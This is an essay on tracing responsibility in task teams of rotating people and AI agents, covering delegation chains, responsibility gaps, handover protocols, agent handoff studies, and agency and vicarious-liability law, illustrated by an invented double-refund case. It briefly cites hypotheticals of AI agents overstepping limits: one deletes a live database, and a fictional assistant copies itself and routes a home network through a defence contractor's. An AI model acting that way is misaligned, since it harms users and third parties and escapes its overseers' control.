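# Tracing responsibility in teams whose human and AI members keep changing

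## Why is responsibility hard to trace in a team put together for one task?

A task team is a group of people and AI systems that an organisation assembles for one piece of work and disbands afterwards. In a software company, it might include a manager who wants a change, a contractor on loan, whichever engineer is on duty that day, and several AI agents that write the code. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending payments, rather than only producing text. If the work later turns out to have caused harm, somebody has to establish which person, agent or component did or caused what. This is called attribution, and most questions about compensation, blame or repair depend on it.

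Responsibility is hard to trace in any large organisation. It is harder to trace in a team put together for one task, because the members change during the work and most of them are gone once it ends.

### Agents, instances and sub-agents

An AI agent is built on a model, the trained network that generates each next step. The agent's operator gives the model a prompt, which contains the instructions for the job, and permissions, which determine what tools the agent can use. An agent instance is one run of an agent, with its own instructions, permissions and history, and it ends when the run closes. The same agent may have thousands of instances, but each edit to a file comes from one particular instance.

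Larger jobs use several agents. An agent called an orchestrator divides the task and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do one part each. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, describes the handover. The orchestrator writes a delegation message that summarises the job. The sub-agent normally starts with that message, its own prompt and the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation that led to the request. It works separately and returns a summary. Each new call creates a new instance, although the orchestrator can also resume many of the old ones. By default, sub-agents can start more sub-agents, down to three layers, and a session has no limit on the total. In a looser arrangement, which Anthropic calls an agent team, the instances message each other directly and share a task list.

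This produces a delegation chain, the series of handoffs from the person who asked for the work to the person or AI agent that carried out an action. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They think current systems mostly just divide up the task. They also worry that in long chains where every agent complies with any request that breaks no safety rule, a small misreading near the top will be passed all the way down. A chain can also include AI agents handing work to people.

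### Five meanings of "responsible"

Calling someone "responsible" can mean at least five different things. *Hart on Responsibility* introduces the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification of these meanings with his story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was also responsible for the loss of the ship, because he caused it.

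*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hart's list to AI and sets out when each sense of responsibility applies. The first four rows of the table follow its conditions. The duty to answer needs its own row because a person can owe an explanation for something she did not cause.

| Sense | The claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused it | A person, agent or event contributed to the outcome | The contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome |
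| Having the role | A task or duty belongs to someone's position | The role is clear, fits the context, is achievable and does not conflict with the person's other duties |
| Being legally liable | The law can impose punishment or compensation | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm within the scope of the duty |
| Deserving blame | Resentment, censure or a demand for apology is fair | The person was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care |
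| Having to answer (accountability) | Someone must explain the outcome and respond to it | A position, promise or rule imposes the duty, whether or not the person caused the outcome |

The table's test for causation, which lawyers abbreviate to NESS, is complicated because the everyday test can miss causes. Under the everyday test, something caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a boat has two holes, each big enough to sink it. Plugging one would not have saved the boat, so under the everyday test neither hole caused the sinking. Under NESS both did, because each hole belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to sink the boat and would not have been enough without that hole.

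These senses of responsibility overlap but are not the same. Causing harm is part of deserving blame for it, but is never enough on its own. Holding a role does not make anyone liable unless the other conditions for liability are also met. Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong without having done wrong itself. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI agent can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Their legal reason is that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and their moral reason is that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Unlike the legal reason, which describes current law, the moral reason is a philosophical position, though they describe the more general view that AI systems are not moral agents as the dominant one.

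So an investigator who finds that a sub-agent wrote the faulty line can fill in the first row for that sub-agent, but the last three rows stay empty until the investigator traces the work back to people or companies.

### Too many contributors, or nobody with enough control

Two older ideas explain why those rows can stay empty. The first, from political theory, is what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the two usual responses, one based on hierarchy and the other on collective responsibility, both distorted the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance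 or under compulsion.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applied the same two questions to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. He found that they can trace responsibility further than people assume, provided that nobody accepts the standard excuses too quickly. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, but if it clears one person it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, unless it comes from negligence. An executive who did not foresee which crew would skip which safety step is still responsible if she should have known that such mistakes were likely.

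Thompson admits that even after an inquiry has found every individual fault, the faults may look small beside the damage. He would therefore make named people responsible for overseeing and changing an organisation's structure, so that after the next failure it is clear whose duty that was.

The second idea, from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), is about machines. Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This division no longer works when a machine learns in use. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars records images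 of the ground it crosses and how hard each stretch was to cross, steers by those records, and falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody had enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

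The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap are different failures, though people often confuse them. With many hands, several people each have part of the control, and an inquiry with complete information could establish what each of them did, knew and could have done. In a responsibility gap, complete information would only confirm that no person could have predicted or prevented the action. Better records and clearer roles therefore help with many hands but do not close a true gap. In that case, a society has to decide who will bear the loss even though no one had control, or choose not to use the machine.

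Researchers disagree about how often true gaps occur. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, accept that agentic failures tend to end up as "everyone's and no one's", but they reject "the system acted autonomously" as an explanation. If an agent deletes a live database, one person defined the permissions that allowed it, another designed the training, and another authorised the deployment. On that account, many apparent gaps are cases of many hands in which the human contributions are hidden. Matthias himself partly allows for this, noting that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a learning machine without adequate warnings.

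Many current agents also differ from his machines, which were unpredictable largely because they kept learning on the job. These agents run on models whose weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed between releases. Their behaviour is still hard to predict because the text that reaches the model varies, and some of it is written by other agents. But this arrangement leaves more for an inquiry to examine.

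On the other side, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) extends the responsibility gap from single machines to groups of people and AI agents. It proves, within a formal model, that once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold, no engineering can prevent the gap. The threshold can in principle be computed, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular team has passed it. For a small team doing routine work, the problem of many hands is probably a better first guess at why responsibility is hard to trace.

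AI agents make responsibility harder to trace. In a human hierarchy, a chain of command establishes who is ultimately responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds no equivalent among agents. The orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of how a sub-agent reached its result, while the sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. Responsibility can also extend beyond the company to the outside firms that supply agents' tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that these firms fall under neither of the main provider categories in the EU's AI Act.

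### What changing membership adds

Thompson mentions in passing that some of the people who designed a faulty organisation "are no longer around". In a team put together for one task, it is normal for members to be gone, AI systems as well as people.

People rotate between shifts, finish contracts and change employers. Someone who takes over halfway through a task inherits decisions without the reasons for them. The person who made a decision may work elsewhere by the time someone asks what she knew when she made it.

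Agent instances end with the job. By default, Claude Code deletes sub-agents' transcripts after 30 days. A later agent can also take an earlier one's name, so the software checks whether a name still refers to the same agent before it delivers a message. The new agent starts without the earlier one's history, so if someone asks it why the earlier agent wrote a line last month, it will answer without remembering the reason.

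*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example in which an ordinary user lets an assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents that probed the router no longer exist, and no one claims the instance that authorised the routing. Deleting agents, copying them and mixing models are already ordinary features of agent software.

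An agent can also keep its name while its parts change. Arbel and colleagues compare such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time, and ask at what point new weights, a modified prompt and a new conversation make it a different agent. Suppliers differ in how much of this change they allow. Anthropic states that from its 4.6 generation onwards it does not alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a name ending in "latest" moves to the newest general release, even across generations, and some pre-release models can change without notice. Suppliers also retire models, though OpenAI, on its *Deprecations* page, ordinarily promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one.

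A fixed model ID is of limited help in tracing responsibility, because the model is only one part of the agent. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug in how sessions worked, and added a prompt instruction to shorten output. Combined with other prompt changes, that instruction reduced code quality. It affected three models, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The three changes reached different users at different times, and the company's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. If Anthropic needed weeks to separate these causes, a customer with one bad result and no record of the settings has little chance of doing so.

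Finally, knowledge is split among members who never met. Members leave out details when they delegate a task, and more when they summarize the results. The reviewer sees the finished code but not the request behind it, and whoever approves the release may see only that a review took place. Colleagues in a stable team can fill these gaps from memory, but after a team disperses, all that remains is what someone wrote down, ideally in an audit log, a time-ordered record that other people can check later.

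The main problem with changing membership is therefore lost evidence. Thompson's second question is about what a person knew and what else the person could have done, and members take that information with them when they leave.

### The double-refund case

The following case is invented.

A manager asks for a new refund rule. An orchestrator divides the work and starts two sub-agents. Each independently writes a retry, code that resends a payment request if no confirmation arrives. Both retries share a fault that can make them pay a customer twice.

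A contractor on loan from a consultancy reviews the code and misses the fault. The release then needs a sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person. This falls to the on-call engineer, who handles releases and breakdowns during a shift and has only just taken over. The engineer also misses the fault and approves the release. The rule goes live, and the agent instances close.

Either sub-agent's fault was enough by itself to cause the harm. Either check, the contractor's or the engineer's, would have stopped it.

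In week two, the vendor updates the model behind the agents. In week six, the finance department finds 400 double refunds. The average overpayment is €120, so the company has lost €48,000.

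## How do human teams keep responsibility clear when people rotate?

Fire crews, hospital wards and film sets replace people in the middle of a job. To keep track of who is in charge, they attach responsibility to a role instead of a person. A role such as incident commander or night doctor has fixed duties and normally one holder at a time. When the holder leaves, the team explicitly transfers the role to someone else. An investigator who knows what the role required and when it changed hands can work out who was responsible at any moment.

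A transfer also has to pass on knowledge. Someone can hold a role and answer for it without knowing what the previous holder knew.

### Transfer of command

The Incident Command System is the structure that US emergency services use to manage fires, floods and similar events. The post of incident commander often changes hands as an incident grows. *Transfer of Command*, a training handout, gives five steps:

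1. The incoming commander assesses the situation, if at all possible in person and together with the current commander.
2. The current commander briefs the newcomer, preferably face to face. The briefing has eleven items, including what has happened, the current plan, who is assigned where, what might happen next, and what authority the agency has delegated.
3. The incoming commander chooses the time of the transfer.
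4. At that time, notice goes to headquarters, the senior staff and everyone working on the incident.
5. The new commander may give the old one another job on the incident, which keeps first-hand knowledge at the site.

The old commander is in charge until the announced time, however much the newcomer already knows, and the newcomer is in charge from then on. Newcomers choose the time themselves, after the briefing, so they can't easily claim later that they were forced to take over before they understood the situation.

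The system also produces evidence of each handover. *Transfer of Command*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), tells commanders to state clearly when command passes and to record it. FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* adds that they must document the briefing and save it so that it can be retrieved during and after the incident. A standard form holds the objectives, a sketch map, the actions so far and the resources in use. An investigator can therefore check what a commander was told as well as when she took over. These are training materials, though, and a crew under pressure may skip steps.

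### Handover in hospitals

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* defines a handover as a transfer of patient information and accountability between two health professionals. I-PASS, developed by the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her team, is a script for transferring the information. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

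The five elements don't include when responsibility passes, so hospitals have to settle that separately. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* (O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, 2019) describes how two Emory University hospitals do this for anaesthesia. A trainee or anaesthetist stays in the operating theatre throughout, directed by a senior physician, the attending. Several people may care for the patient, but only one attending is responsible at a time, and the anaesthetic record shows whether the attending changed.

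The main evidence for I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of trainee doctors in nine hospitals. Researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Oral handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

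The study had no separate control group, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the fall. However, harm that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which counts against that explanation. The hospitals introduced the script together with workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is hard to tell which part of the programme worked, and a company that copied only the script might not get the same result. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant reduction.

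Later results are mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 705 electronic handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in readmissions. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) reports that, across more than 120,000 operations, handover-related harm fell as use of a structured handover tool rose from about 30% to 90%. That study used existing records, and its senior researcher called for a randomised trial.

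### Does changing people cause harm?

A 2018 cohort study from Ontario suggested that handovers in anaesthesia are dangerous in themselves, which would be a reason to have fewer of them. A randomised trial by Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*, did not suggest this. Both studied complete handovers, in which one anaesthetist takes over from another for good, and counted deaths, readmissions and serious complications within 30 days.

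| | Ontario cohort | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| How patients came to have a handover | In the ordinary course of care | By random assignment |
| Patients | 313,066, of whom 5,941 had a handover | 1,817, of whom 908 were assigned a handover |
| Operations | Major surgery, 28% of it urgent | Scheduled major surgery, no nights or weekends |
| Bad outcome with a handover | 44% | 30% |
| Bad outcome without one | 29% | 33% |
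| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 6.8 points more, after adjustment (4.5 to 9.1 more) | 2.5 points fewer (6.8 fewer to 1.9 more) |

Much of the raw gap in Ontario arose because operations with a handover were longer, averaging 321 minutes against 199 for the rest, and more often urgent. Long, urgent operations go wrong more often even without a handover. Adjusting for such differences cut the gap from 14.1 points to 6.8.

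O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues show how much the choice of adjustments can matter. In 12,111 operations, a change of attending physician was associated with 58% higher odds of a bad outcome. Adjusting for age, sex and general health reduced the increase to 51%. Adjusting also for the length, complexity and timing of the operation reduced it to 5%, which was not statistically significant.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Ontario researchers had already adjusted for length and urgency. But they did not know what time of day a handover took place or how experienced the replacement was. Random assignment balances such factors between the groups, including those nobody recorded.

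The German trial was also large enough to detect an effect the size of Ontario's. The upper limit of its confidence interval was 1.9 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, well below the bottom of Ontario's range, so an effect as large as Ontario's is unlikely in the conditions the trial tested.

The trial's conditions were favourable, however. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient, so a complete handover may remove the only anaesthetist who knows the case. In the German system, a supervisor covers three or four theatres and might provide some continuity. The trial also left out nights and weekends, when staff are tired. None of the hospitals had a standard handover protocol, but Melanie Meersch-Dini said in a talk for Rethinking Clinical Trials that her team told the clinicians what information to pass on, though not how. Confounding probably accounts for the larger part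 of the disagreement, and staffing and hours for some of the rest.

A newer review seems to support the Ontario result but does not settle the matter. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 13 cohort studies with the German trial. Their pooled estimate, from the eight studies that measured death and complications together, was a 44% higher risk. That is hard to reconcile with their table of adjusted results, where six of the eight studies lie between 11% lower and 9% higher and only one small study reaches 44%. The pooled figure may therefore rest partly on unadjusted data. Zou and colleagues say that they cannot establish causation, and that most of the studies defined a handover as a change of personnel and reported little about what people told each other.

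All this research measures error and harm to patients. It is good evidence that the content of a handover matters, but only indirect evidence about whether anyone could later work out who was responsible.

### Organisations made of strangers

Roles coordinate doctors and firefighters, who train for them for years. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017), in *Flash Organizations*, asked whether roles could also coordinate freelancers who had never met. They took the idea partly from film crews, where a boom operator and a grip can work together because each knows the other's job. Their platform, Foundry, let a project leader define a role by the skills it needed, then hired someone for it from the online marketplace Upwork in an average of 14 minutes.

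Each task had a description, the inputs it needed from other tasks, the outputs it had to supply to them, and one person directly responsible for completing it. New workers had a guided introduction of less than five minutes to their role and its place in the hierarchy. When they finished a task, they uploaded the result and answered questions to record any decisions. The person one level up then accepted the work or sent it back. Changes to the organisation went through a similar review, and Foundry kept the earlier versions. So at any moment, one person had the task, another had the power to accept the work, and the leader had whatever authority she had not delegated.

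Three such organisations used 93 freelancers to complete 639 tasks in six weeks. They produced an app for ambulance crews, a card game, and a web portal for planning workshops. When one team lead struggled to make a plan, the organisation's leader gave the role to a colleague and kept the former lead on as a programmer. Outside experts judged all three products acceptable.

The study shows that strangers in defined roles can finish complex work, but it shows little about accountability afterwards, because it had no comparison group and nobody returned months later to trace a fault. When the work came down to small changes such as bug fixes, people saw little need to update the task list, and they just claimed and fixed bugs as they found them. A retry in a refund rule is a change of about that size, so it could also go unrecorded.

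### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this is easy to build into software. An agent instance can fill a defined role, and a log can record the second when one instance took over from another. An instance can also receive a complete record of its predecessor's commands, edits and test results, which few human successors get.

KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much such a record helps in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a new agent continue from the same files. The successor received either the files alone or the files with one of three additions: the full event record, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as test evidence and remaining uncertainty. Successors typically needed 57–59% fewer steps with the full record than with the files alone, and 20–46% fewer with the summary or structured note. Success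 rates improved less, rising by 6 to 15 percentage points with the full record. The gain in success rates from the summary or structured note was not statistically significant for two of the three successor models.

Successors given only the files had the most work to do when the first agent had already seen a test fail and started a repair. Finished code doesn't show what its author tried, what failed or why a line changed, and both a successor and an investigator need to know these things. The structured note has two features worth copying. Software filled in some fields directly from the logs, so those entries did not depend on the departing agent's account. The successor's instructions were to treat the note as historical evidence and check it against the files.

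A complete record isn't always available or best. *AgentBaton* (2026) compares giving a successor the earlier agent's history directly in its context with leaving that history in a log file. A stronger model taking over from a weaker one generally did as well or better with the log file. Results varied when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, perhaps partly because one of the models does not expose its full reasoning, so its successor could not see it. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) also finds that direction matters. On web-search tasks, its measure of recovered quality was 96% when a stronger model took over and 57% when a weaker one did.

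Human handover practices only partly apply to AI agents. If, as Porter and colleagues argue, an agent can have tasks but not duties, a handover between two instances transfers information and permissions, but the duty to answer for the work stays with whoever already held it. Every agent role therefore needs a named person above it, and that person's own shift changes need to be recorded too.

A departing AI agent is also harder to question than a departing person. A new incident commander can keep her predecessor on site, and a doctor taking over a case repeats it back to the colleague handing it over, who can correct her. Once an agent instance closes, nobody can question it unless the operator has kept its state, so a successor that repeats the handover back has to do so before then. If the operator restores the instance later, its answer is new text generated from the saved history, possibly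 by an updated model, so it is weaker evidence than what the log recorded at the time.

There is much less research on handover between agents and people. The few relevant works from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe designs. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that a failing agent should pass a person the conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and a summary of its reasoning. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that already transfer a conversation from an agent to an employee with its history or a summary. It finds no evidence in these examples that anyone checks whether the employee has understood the information. I-PASS includes a step for this check. Without it, a team can use a log to prove that the information arrived, but not that the person understood it.

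### The engineer who had just come on shift

In the double-refund case, the engineer held the on-call role when the release needed approval, so the decision belonged to the engineer, not to the colleague who had just gone home. That colleague still has to answer for the handover, for instance if she knew of a problem with the refund rule and did not mention it.

What the engineer knew is less clear. In a handover modelled on the two older practices, the outgoing engineer would have flagged a pending change to payments as high risk, said what nobody had tested yet, and explained how to stop refunds if something went wrong. The new engineer would have repeated this back, and a log would show when the shift changed. Like an incoming commander, the new engineer could also have held the release until the briefing was complete.

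Even a good briefing might have missed the fault, because the outgoing engineer may never have known that two sub-agents had each written a retry. That information was in the agents' histories. If the engineer had only the finished code, the handover resembled the weakest condition in KC and Budathoki's experiment. A structured note from the orchestrator, listing each sub-agent's changes and the tests it had run, would have shown both retries together, although someone would still have had to notice that either could pay a customer twice.

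The contractor missed the same fault without having just come on shift, so the shift change may not explain the engineer's mistake. A record of the briefing would let an investigator tell whether the engineer ignored a warning or never received it, regardless of what the engineer became responsible for by giving approval.

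## Who is liable when workers are lent, shared or sub-delegated?

The contractor who reviewed the refund code was employed by the consultancy but did the review inside another company's team. If the contractor was careless, either company might have to pay for the loss, so each has a reason to argue that the contractor was really working for the other. Courts have been deciding disputes like this for about two centuries, mostly over carriages, cranes and ships' cargo.

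### Acting on someone else's behalf

The background is the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote its definition, under which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with the power to affect the principal's legal relations. An agent in this sense is a person or a company, and whether software can be one is a separate question.

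Authority can be actual or apparent. A legal agent has actual authority for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. Suppose a company makes someone its head of purchasing but privately tells him not to spend more than €10,000. If he signs a €15,000 order, he has no actual authority for it, but the supplier can probably hold the company to the deal, because his job title made it look as if he could sign. The supplier's belief has to come from something the company said or did, so the purchasing head's own assurance that he is allowed to sign isn't enough.

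A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which is called ratification and has the same effect as authorising the act from the start. Ratification doesn't need a formal statement. If a contractor buys a software licence for the company without permission, and the manager finds out and keeps using the software, that may be enough. But a principal who ratified an act without knowing the important facts can usually avoid being bound by it.

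A legal agent with the authority to do so can appoint a subagent to do part of what the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. For example, if a consultancy takes on work as a client's legal agent and sends one of its employees, that employee is normally a subagent, and the consultancy is responsible to the client for her conduct. But when a manager assigns work to a colleague, both are legal agents of the same company, so assigning the work does not by itself make the manager responsible for the colleague's mistakes.

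### Employees and independent contractors

Authority mostly matters for deciding whom a contract binds. When a careless worker harms somebody, the more important rule is vicarious liability, which makes the employer liable as well as the worker. The usual reason, given by the U.S. Supreme Court in *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909), is that the worker is conducting the employer's affairs, and an employer has a duty to see that its affairs do not injure other people. The rule also lets the victim claim from a second party, usually one with more money.

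The rule covers only what an employee does within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, an employee is within that scope when doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. She is outside it when she acts independently and does not intend to serve the employer at all. Careless work still counts, so a reviewer who skims the code and misses a fault is well within scope. English courts draw a similar line. Gangcuangco, in *Vicarious liability*, reports that in April 2020 the UK's highest court ruled on appeal that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of a private grudge.

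A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The leading recent English case, decided by the UK Supreme Court, was about a doctor who examined people for Barclays Bank and whom patients accused of sexual assault. Lady Hale decided that the bank was not liable because he was in business on his own account, not in a relationship "akin to employment" with the bank. CMS's *Supreme Court finds employers less likely to be vicariously liable* lists the facts that counted: he could refuse examinations, had other clients, and no doubt had his own liability insurance. A retainer that obliged him to accept the work might have made a difference.

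Under US law, a principal that hires an independent contractor can still be liable for its own carelessness, either in choosing someone unsuitable or in failing to supervise them (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). How much supervision the principal owes depends on the work. A company that let an unvetted freelancer approve changes to its payment system could be at fault even though the freelancer was not an employee.

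The word "contractor" covers both self-employed people, like the doctor, and salaried employees whom a consultancy or staffing firm lends out. A lent worker clearly has an employer, and the argument is about which company it was when the accident happened.

### Whose worker was he?

In *Standard Oil*, a longshoreman named Anderson was working in the hold of the *Susquehanna* when a load of oil cases came down unexpectedly and struck him. He worked for a stevedore, a firm that loads ships. The stevedore's employees did all the loading except the hoisting, which the stevedore paid Standard Oil $1.50 a thousand to do. Standard Oil owned the steam winch, which was on the dock about fifty feet from the hatch, and employed the winchman. He couldn't see when to lower each load, so one of the stevedore's men signaled from the deck with a whistle. The winchman lowered the load that struck Anderson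 before hearing the whistle.

Standard Oil argued that the winchman, who worked the stevedore's hours and obeyed the stevedore's whistle, had become the stevedore's servant for the job. The court disagreed and found Standard Oil liable. It held that the issue is whose work the person was doing, and that the usual way to find out is to ask who had the power to control and direct him. Lawyers call these the "whose business" test and the control test. Wages and the right to dismiss are useful but not decisive evidence for both.

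The court reasoned that when a company supplies workers and puts them under another firm's exclusive control, they become that firm's servants for the time being. But a company that agrees to do a piece of work itself, using its own people, remains responsible for them. Standard Oil had sold hoisting as a service rather than lending out its winchman, so it remained responsible for him. The court regarded the whistle as information he needed in order to cooperate, not as an order.

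*Murray v Currie*, an older English case that the court discussed, involved a similar job but reached the opposite answer. A shipowner lent a stevedore a winch and some sailors, and one of the sailors worked the winch carelessly and injured one of the stevedore's men. The shipowner was not liable because the sailor counted as the stevedore's servant, since the stevedore had chosen which work the sailors did and directed them while they did it.

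English law makes it difficult for an employer who lends out a worker to escape liability for the worker's negligence. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores, and the driver negligently injured a worker. Under the hire contract he was the stevedores' employee, but the House of Lords still held the board liable. The stevedores could tell him what to lift and where to put it, but not how to drive the crane, and his driving caused the accident. Viscount Simon said that a permanent employer who wants to shift responsibility bears a heavy burden.

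Under this approach, liability depends on who had the right to control how the negligent act was done, whether or not anyone exercised it that day. Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* adds that the contract between the two companies cannot change what either owes the injured person.

Lenders sometimes avoid liability for the workers they lend. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure Ltd and others* (2006), a doorman supplied to a nightclub by a security firm assaulted and severely injured a customer. The English Court of Appeal held that only the club was vicariously liable, because control had effectively passed to it. Thompsons' *In a claim for negligence, the essential question is* describes how the club's managers decided whom to admit, told the doormen where to stand and when to move, and controlled in detail how they did the job. The contract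 described the doorman as the security firm's employee, but the High Court had called this "neither here nor there", according to *Tighter law needed on "temps"*.

### Two employers at once

English courts long assumed that a worker could have only one employer for the purpose of liability, so either the lender or the borrower had to pay, but not both. The assumption went back to an 1826 case about hired horses. The Court of Appeal abandoned it in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005).

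Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems (Tyneside) Limited v (1) Thermal Transfer (Northern) Limited* (2006) describes a case in which a factory owner hired a firm to install air conditioning. That firm subcontracted some of the work to a second firm, Darwell, which got a fitter, Mr Megson, and his mate, Mr Strang, from a third firm, CAT. Mr Horsley, whom Darwell had engaged, supervised them. Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings, and Strang took a short cut back through the new ducting instead of using the crawling boards. This set off the sprinklers, and the water did extensive damage.

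The trial judge believed that he had to choose one firm, and he chose CAT. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice May asked who was entitled, and perhaps obliged, to give orders that would have prevented the negligent act. Megson and Horsley could each have told Strang not to crawl through the ducts, so the court held both of their firms liable and made each contribute half.

Lord Justice Rix agreed with the result but doubted that control should be the only test. He preferred to ask whether the worker was so closely integrated into both firms that, in fairness, both should be liable for his carelessness. The two tests can give different answers. A specialist may be fully part of the team that uses her even if nobody tells her how to do her work, and a casual helper may take orders from a team without being part of it.

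In *Various Claimants v The Catholic Child Welfare Society and Others* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that it was fair for a Catholic teaching order to share vicarious liability with the managers of a residential school, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2012) reports. Men who had attended the school alleged that members of the order had abused them there. The managers employed the brothers, but the order sent them to the school and bound them by detailed rules and a vow of obedience.

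### Why these tests are hard to apply to temporary teams

All these tests depend on who had control at the moment of the mistake. That was already hard to determine on a dock, and in a task team control can change several times a day. A contractor may take a task from the client's manager in the morning, follow the consultancy's method to do it, and answer a question from another supplier's engineer in the afternoon.

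Much of the direction is also in writing and hard to classify. A ticket that reads "please review this change before release" could be an order, or it could be more of a signal, like the whistle on the *Susquehanna*. House rules raise the same problem. In a later railway case that Justia reproduces, train crews had to obey another company's rules and orders while on its track. The court treated this as coordination, and the crews remained their own company's employees. A contractor who follows the client's coding standard may likewise still be the consultancy's worker, but a manager who uses the standard to dictate how each review proceeds is acting more like the nightclub.

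The control test is even weaker for skilled work, because nobody tells a code reviewer how to read each line. The test then depends on who had the right to tell her, which a team that existed for nine days may never have discussed. Rix's test may not help much either, because a contractor who joined on Monday is hardly part of the client's organisation but may be doing exactly the same work as its permanent staff.

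Lawyers disagree about the outcome even when the facts are settled. Neyers (2006), in *Hawley v. Luminar Leisure*, wrote that the court's use of *Viasystems* in the nightclub case seemed "off" to him. The security firm had supplied its own foreman, which on May's test looks like a reason to hold both companies liable. Pinsent Masons, writing before AI agents were involved, expected trouble in small firms that outsource only part of their IT work, because the people involved work as one team and take instructions from both sides.

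### When nobody knows the whole story

Temporary teams split knowledge as well as control. This hardly matters for some kinds of liability, such as negligence, where a claim depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed and can succeed even if nobody noticed anything. It matters more for fraud and many crimes, which require actual knowledge or something close to it, because a company can know things only through its people.

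The basic rule is imputation. If a legal agent knows a fact that is important to her duties, the law usually treats the principal as knowing it too, whether or not she passed it on. Exceptions include cases where she is acting against the principal's interests or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. Courts have generally also held that a company does not lose such knowledge when the employee leaves, which matters a good deal for teams that disperse.

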